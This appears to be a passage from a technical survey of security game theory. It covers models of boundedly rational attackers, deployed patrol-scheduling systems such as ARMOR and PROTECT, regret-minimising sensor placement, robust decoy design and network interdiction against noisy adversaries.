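In 51% of 100 test games, a statistical test at the 5% level could not reject the weighted sum as a model of people's choices, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Although the test rejected the weighted sum in about half of the games, a defence built on it still did well against MATCH. The table shows in how many of the 22 sets of payoffs one defence was significantly better than the other.

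| Players | Doors and guards | Weighted-sum defence better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 and 3 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 and 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, old weights | 24 and 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, refitted weights | 24 and 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly. The weighted-sum defence beat DOBSS against them in all 22 cases, and the difference was significant in 19.

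In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. Nguyen and colleagues chose the 22 sets of payoffs so that the competing methods would recommend clearly different defences. This makes the methods easier to tell apart, but the choice between them probably matters less in a typical game. When the researchers gave MATCH the weighted sum and a tuned β, their own method's lead shrank to five wins against three.

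In each of these experiments, people make a single choice. When the game is repeated, they also respond to how their last attack went. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues criticise earlier models for ignoring this. But a player who picks a new target each round still doesn't have to plan a route in which each step makes the next possible, as an intruder in an MDP does. Someone who takes the best action 90% of the time at each of five steps follows the whole best plan only 59% of the time. The weights from the door games don't show which wrong action such a person would take.

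### Systems in daily use

ARMOR, the scheduling system built on DOBSS, has planned checkpoints and patrols at Los Angeles airport since August 2007. The Federal Air Marshals began using a similar system, IRIS, in October 2009, and the US Coast Guard introduced PROTECT for patrols in the port of Boston in 2011. PROTECT uses a quantal response model of the attacker instead of assuming perfect rationality.

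These dates show that security agencies could run the software and found it worth keeping. Showing that it prevents attacks is much harder, because attacks on airports and ports are rare. Suppose an airport would face one attack every 20 years on average, and better schedules halved that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack would rise only from 61% to 78%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the schedules work.

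Developers have therefore used other tests. For PROTECT, they compared the new schedules with earlier ones drawn up by people, and asked a team to study the port as an attacker would. Such tests can show that patrols have become less predictable and cover important places more often, but not how a real attacker would react.

Fare inspection on trains offers better evidence because riders without tickets are common. Jiang, Delle Fave and colleagues designed patrols for the Los Angeles Metro using an MDP for the defender, in which the state is the officers' place and time and the actions are to ride a train or check a station. Officers who stop to write a citation can miss their next train, so a fixed timetable soon becomes useless. An MDP policy still gives them an action for wherever they end up.

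The attacker's problem is simple here because each rider travels a fixed route and decides only whether to buy a ticket. With a fare of 2 dollars and a fine of 100, a rider who cares only about money buys a ticket if the chance of an inspection is above 2%. That chance is linear in the patrol's occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best patrol even with many types of rider. The MDP models the defender's patrol, whereas in network intrusion it models the attacker's planning.

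The researchers also ran a controlled trial on the trains. Officers following the computed patrols caught more people without tickets than officers who followed random schedules and could depart from them at their discretion. This is evidence that the computed patrols catch more evaders in the field, but not that they deter evasion, since a higher catch can result from better-placed officers or from more evasion. Measuring deterrence would require an independent estimate of how many riders travel without a ticket.

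Park rangers collect similar data, since poachers leave snares behind. In field tests in Uganda, rangers found more snares where a model had predicted high risk than where it had predicted low risk. These results support the model's predictions of where poachers go, but they do not show whether an optimised patrol reduces poaching over several seasons, after the poachers have adapted to it.

### Several possible attackers

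A defender who is unsure what the attacker wants can average over the possible types, as Letchford and Vorobeychik do. If type i has probability pᵢ, the problem is

choose x in X to maximise Σᵢ pᵢ V_D(x, πᵢ), where each πᵢ is a best response for type i.

Each attacker type plans separately against the same defence x, so DOBSS needs only one yes-or-no variable for each type and target. With eight types and ten targets, that is 80 variables, although there are 10⁸ combinations of replies. The problem is still NP-hard in general, and in the tests of Pita and colleagues DOBSS failed to finish a problem of this size within 20 minutes. Against attackers who plan in an MDP, a defender who places sensors can use the strong-duality program, which needs no more yes-or-no variables as the number of types grows.

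A defender who can't estimate the probabilities pᵢ could prepare for the worst type instead, but this can give poor guidance. Suppose one type wants an asset that no sensor can protect. The worst case is then the same for every placement, so the defender learns nothing about where to put its sensors. The worst-case regret that Ma and colleagues minimise in their sensor paper avoids this. In the zero-sum case, let Vᵢ(x) be the best value of attacker type i against placement x, and let V̄ᵢ be that type's value against the placement designed for it alone. The defender solves

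choose x in X to minimise the largest of Vᵢ(x) − V̄ᵢ over all types i.

The unprotectable asset adds the same amount to Vᵢ(x) and V̄ᵢ, so the other types decide the placement.

To compute the solution, the defender first solves the ordinary problem once per type to find the constants V̄ᵢ. It then solves one MILP that contains a copy of the attacker's Bellman inequalities for each type, all with the same sensors. This MILP minimises a number y that must be at least Vᵢ − V̄ᵢ for every i.

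Ma and colleagues tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where moves slip sideways 20% of the time. One type of attacker values a cash target at 15 and gold and diamond targets at 12 each, and the other type reverses these values. The table shows the defender's regret with two sensors.

| Placement | Regret if the attacker is type 1 | Regret if the attacker is type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best against type 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
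| Best against type 2 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The attackers' values under the third placement were 6.12 and 7.04. This placement is also the best of the three on average if the probability of type 1 is between about 27% and 72%. A defender who knows the odds only roughly would therefore choose it by either method, unless a fourth placement does better.

Low regret doesn't mean good protection. The worst-case regret rose from 0.22 with one sensor to 0.48 with two and 0.77 with three, even though the attacker's expected value fell each time. Regret can rise because each extra sensor also improves the placement the defender could have chosen had it known the attacker's type. With four sensors, the defender could block every route, and the regret was 0.

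Each solution took less than a second in the zero-sum game, but between 77 seconds and three hours when the defender had its own costs for the three targets. Kouam and Rass built their 2026 sensor model on the same formalism.

### Leaving a margin

A decoy can fail because the attacker slightly misjudges its value or breaks a tie in a way that hurts the defender. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* uses interior-point solutions to protect against both. Each attack policy is a best response within some region of decoy values. The method looks for a region whose policy gives the defender its best possible payoff, and then for the point in that region furthest from the edge. The distance from that point to the edge is the margin c. If the attacker's errors about the decoys' values add up to less than c, the defender still gets its best possible payoff, however the attacker breaks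 ties.

In the six-node network, where the decoy's threshold is 8/9, a budget of 1 allows y = 1, with a margin of 0.11, while a budget of exactly 8/9 leaves no margin. This illustrates a general theorem in the paper, that a choice with a positive margin exists exactly when the defender can reach its best payoff under strong tie-breaking without spending the whole budget. If this condition fails, no allocation can secure that payoff against every way of breaking ties.

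The theorem assumes that the defender cares only about whether the attacker ends at a decoy. Suppose two equally good routes lead to the same decoy, and one of them passes through a customer database. Adding value to the decoy makes both routes more attractive by the same amount, so no decoy value can steer the attacker away from the database. For defenders who care about the route, the paper gives a sufficient condition for robustness, but it is not yet known when that condition can be met.

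The tests compared this method with a standard MILP that returns any optimal allocation. On a small probabilistic attack graph, both solutions led a rational attacker to a decoy and gave the defender a value of 0.655. If the attacker broke ties against the defender, the standard solution gave only 0.248, while the solution with a margin still gave 0.655. On a 6 × 6 grid, the standard solution's value fell from 0.433 to about 0.40. On a 10 × 10 grid, the two solutions did almost equally well. The extra computation took 10 to 20 rounds, and one round on the 6 × 6 grid took up to 354 seconds.

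A margin also gives some protection against a softmax attacker. With temperature τ, the defender keeps at least the fraction

1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of its payoff, where |A| is the number of actions and b is the gap between the attacker's best value and the next best value among its deterministic policies. With two actions, γ = 0.8 and b = 0.1, this is 93% at τ = 0.001 but only 31% at τ = 0.01.

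The test results were somewhat better than this bound suggests. At τ = 0.01, the solution with a margin was within 0.01 of the payoff against a rational attacker in all three environments. At τ = 0.1, it got 0.583 on the attack graph but almost nothing on the two grids. No defender could have done much better on the 6 × 6 grid, where even one who knew the temperature got almost nothing. On the 10 × 10 grid, a defender who knew the temperature got 0.194, while the solution with a margin got 0.001.

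People may well be noisy enough to cause the failures seen in the simulations, which came at a temperature of 0.1 where a real target is worth 1. A λ of 0.77 corresponds to a temperature of 1.3 points in games where the best prize is worth at most 10, or about 0.13 of the top prize. For the intelligence experts, the figure is about 0.11. The comparison is rough because the door games had one step and the grids have many, but it suggests that a margin protects better against a nearly rational planner than against an ordinary person.

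### Noisy choices along a route

Designing for noisy attackers from the start is harder in a network, because the defender must add up over every route an attacker might take. In 2024, Mai, Bose and colleagues, in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, did this for a defender who randomly assigns guards to critical nodes. The attacker knows the probability of a guard at each node and walks from a start to a destination, and no step fails. If the utilities of the nodes on route r add up to U(r, x), the attacker takes that route with probability

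P(r|x) = exp(U(r, x)/μ) / Σᵣ′ exp(U(r′, x)/μ),

where μ plays the part of the temperature. Choosing whole routes in this way is equivalent to making a softmax choice at every node while looking ahead.

The sum in the denominator can have an enormous number of terms. A network with 30 layers of two nodes, each linked to both nodes in the next layer, has 2³⁰ routes, or about a billion. But the routes share their later parts, so a computer can work backwards and store one sum per node, 60 in total. The sums for the defender's payoff and its gradient share parts in the same way.

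Mai and colleagues use this in a gradient method. They prove that it finds the best defence when the attacker can pass through only one critical node, but otherwise it may stop at a local optimum. Their second method samples routes, approximates the exponential function with line segments and solves a MILP. Its error has a proven bound, but the number of segments needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of sampled routes, so the MILP quickly becomes large. They report near-optimal solutions on networks of different sizes.

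Neither method gives the defender a value for μ. The door games give an estimate for one choice with all the payoffs on the screen, and an intruder's choice of route may be much noisier or much less noisy. A defender could check several values of μ and prefer a defence that does reasonably well for all of them.

### Whether to assume a best response

In a zero-sum game, a defence that limits the attacker's best response to 0.40 limits every other plan to 0.40 as well. The defender therefore doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's psychology, and the attacker's mistakes can't hurt the defender. This guarantee covers attackers who plan in an MDP, provided that the transition probabilities are right. The experimental results are consistent with it, since in the zero-sum game the defence that made no allowance for anchoring did best against players who knew the probabilities.

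A strategy that guarantees a limit on the attacker's success can be too cautious against attackers who don't respond optimally. In the six-node network with one hidden sensor, the defender tosses a coin between B and C, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.40. Suppose that nine out of ten intruders go through B, perhaps because a popular tool suggests it, and the tenth goes through C. Always placing the hidden sensor on B would cut their average success to 0.08, but if they found out and switched to C, it would rise to 0.80. Always watching B is better than the coin toss as long as more than half of the intruders keep going through B, so the choice depends on how quickly attackers learn.

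When payoffs are not zero-sum, the guarantee disappears. An attacker's small mistake can cost the defender a great deal, as it did in the game where two doors looked almost equally good to the player but differed by nearly five points for the defender. The MATCH rule fits between the two assumptions, and it carries over to an MDP in a simple form. Let π* be the reply that the defender expects. The rule requires, for every policy π,

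V_D(x, π*) − V_D(x, π) ≤ β [ V_A(x, π*) − V_A(x, π) ].

Rearranging the terms shows that π* must maximise βV_A − V_D, so it must also be the best plan for an attacker who values harming the defender as well as reaching its own goals. Checking this requires solving one more MDP, with reward βR_A − R_D. In a zero-sum game V_D = −V_A, so every best response meets this condition for any β ≥ 0.

At y = 1, the decoy in the six-node network passes the test only if β is at least 9, because an attacker who ignores it and goes through B gives up 0.10 while the defender loses 0.90. With β = 1, the value in the first MATCH experiments, the defender could rely on the decoy only if it looked worth at least 1.89 times as much as the real target.
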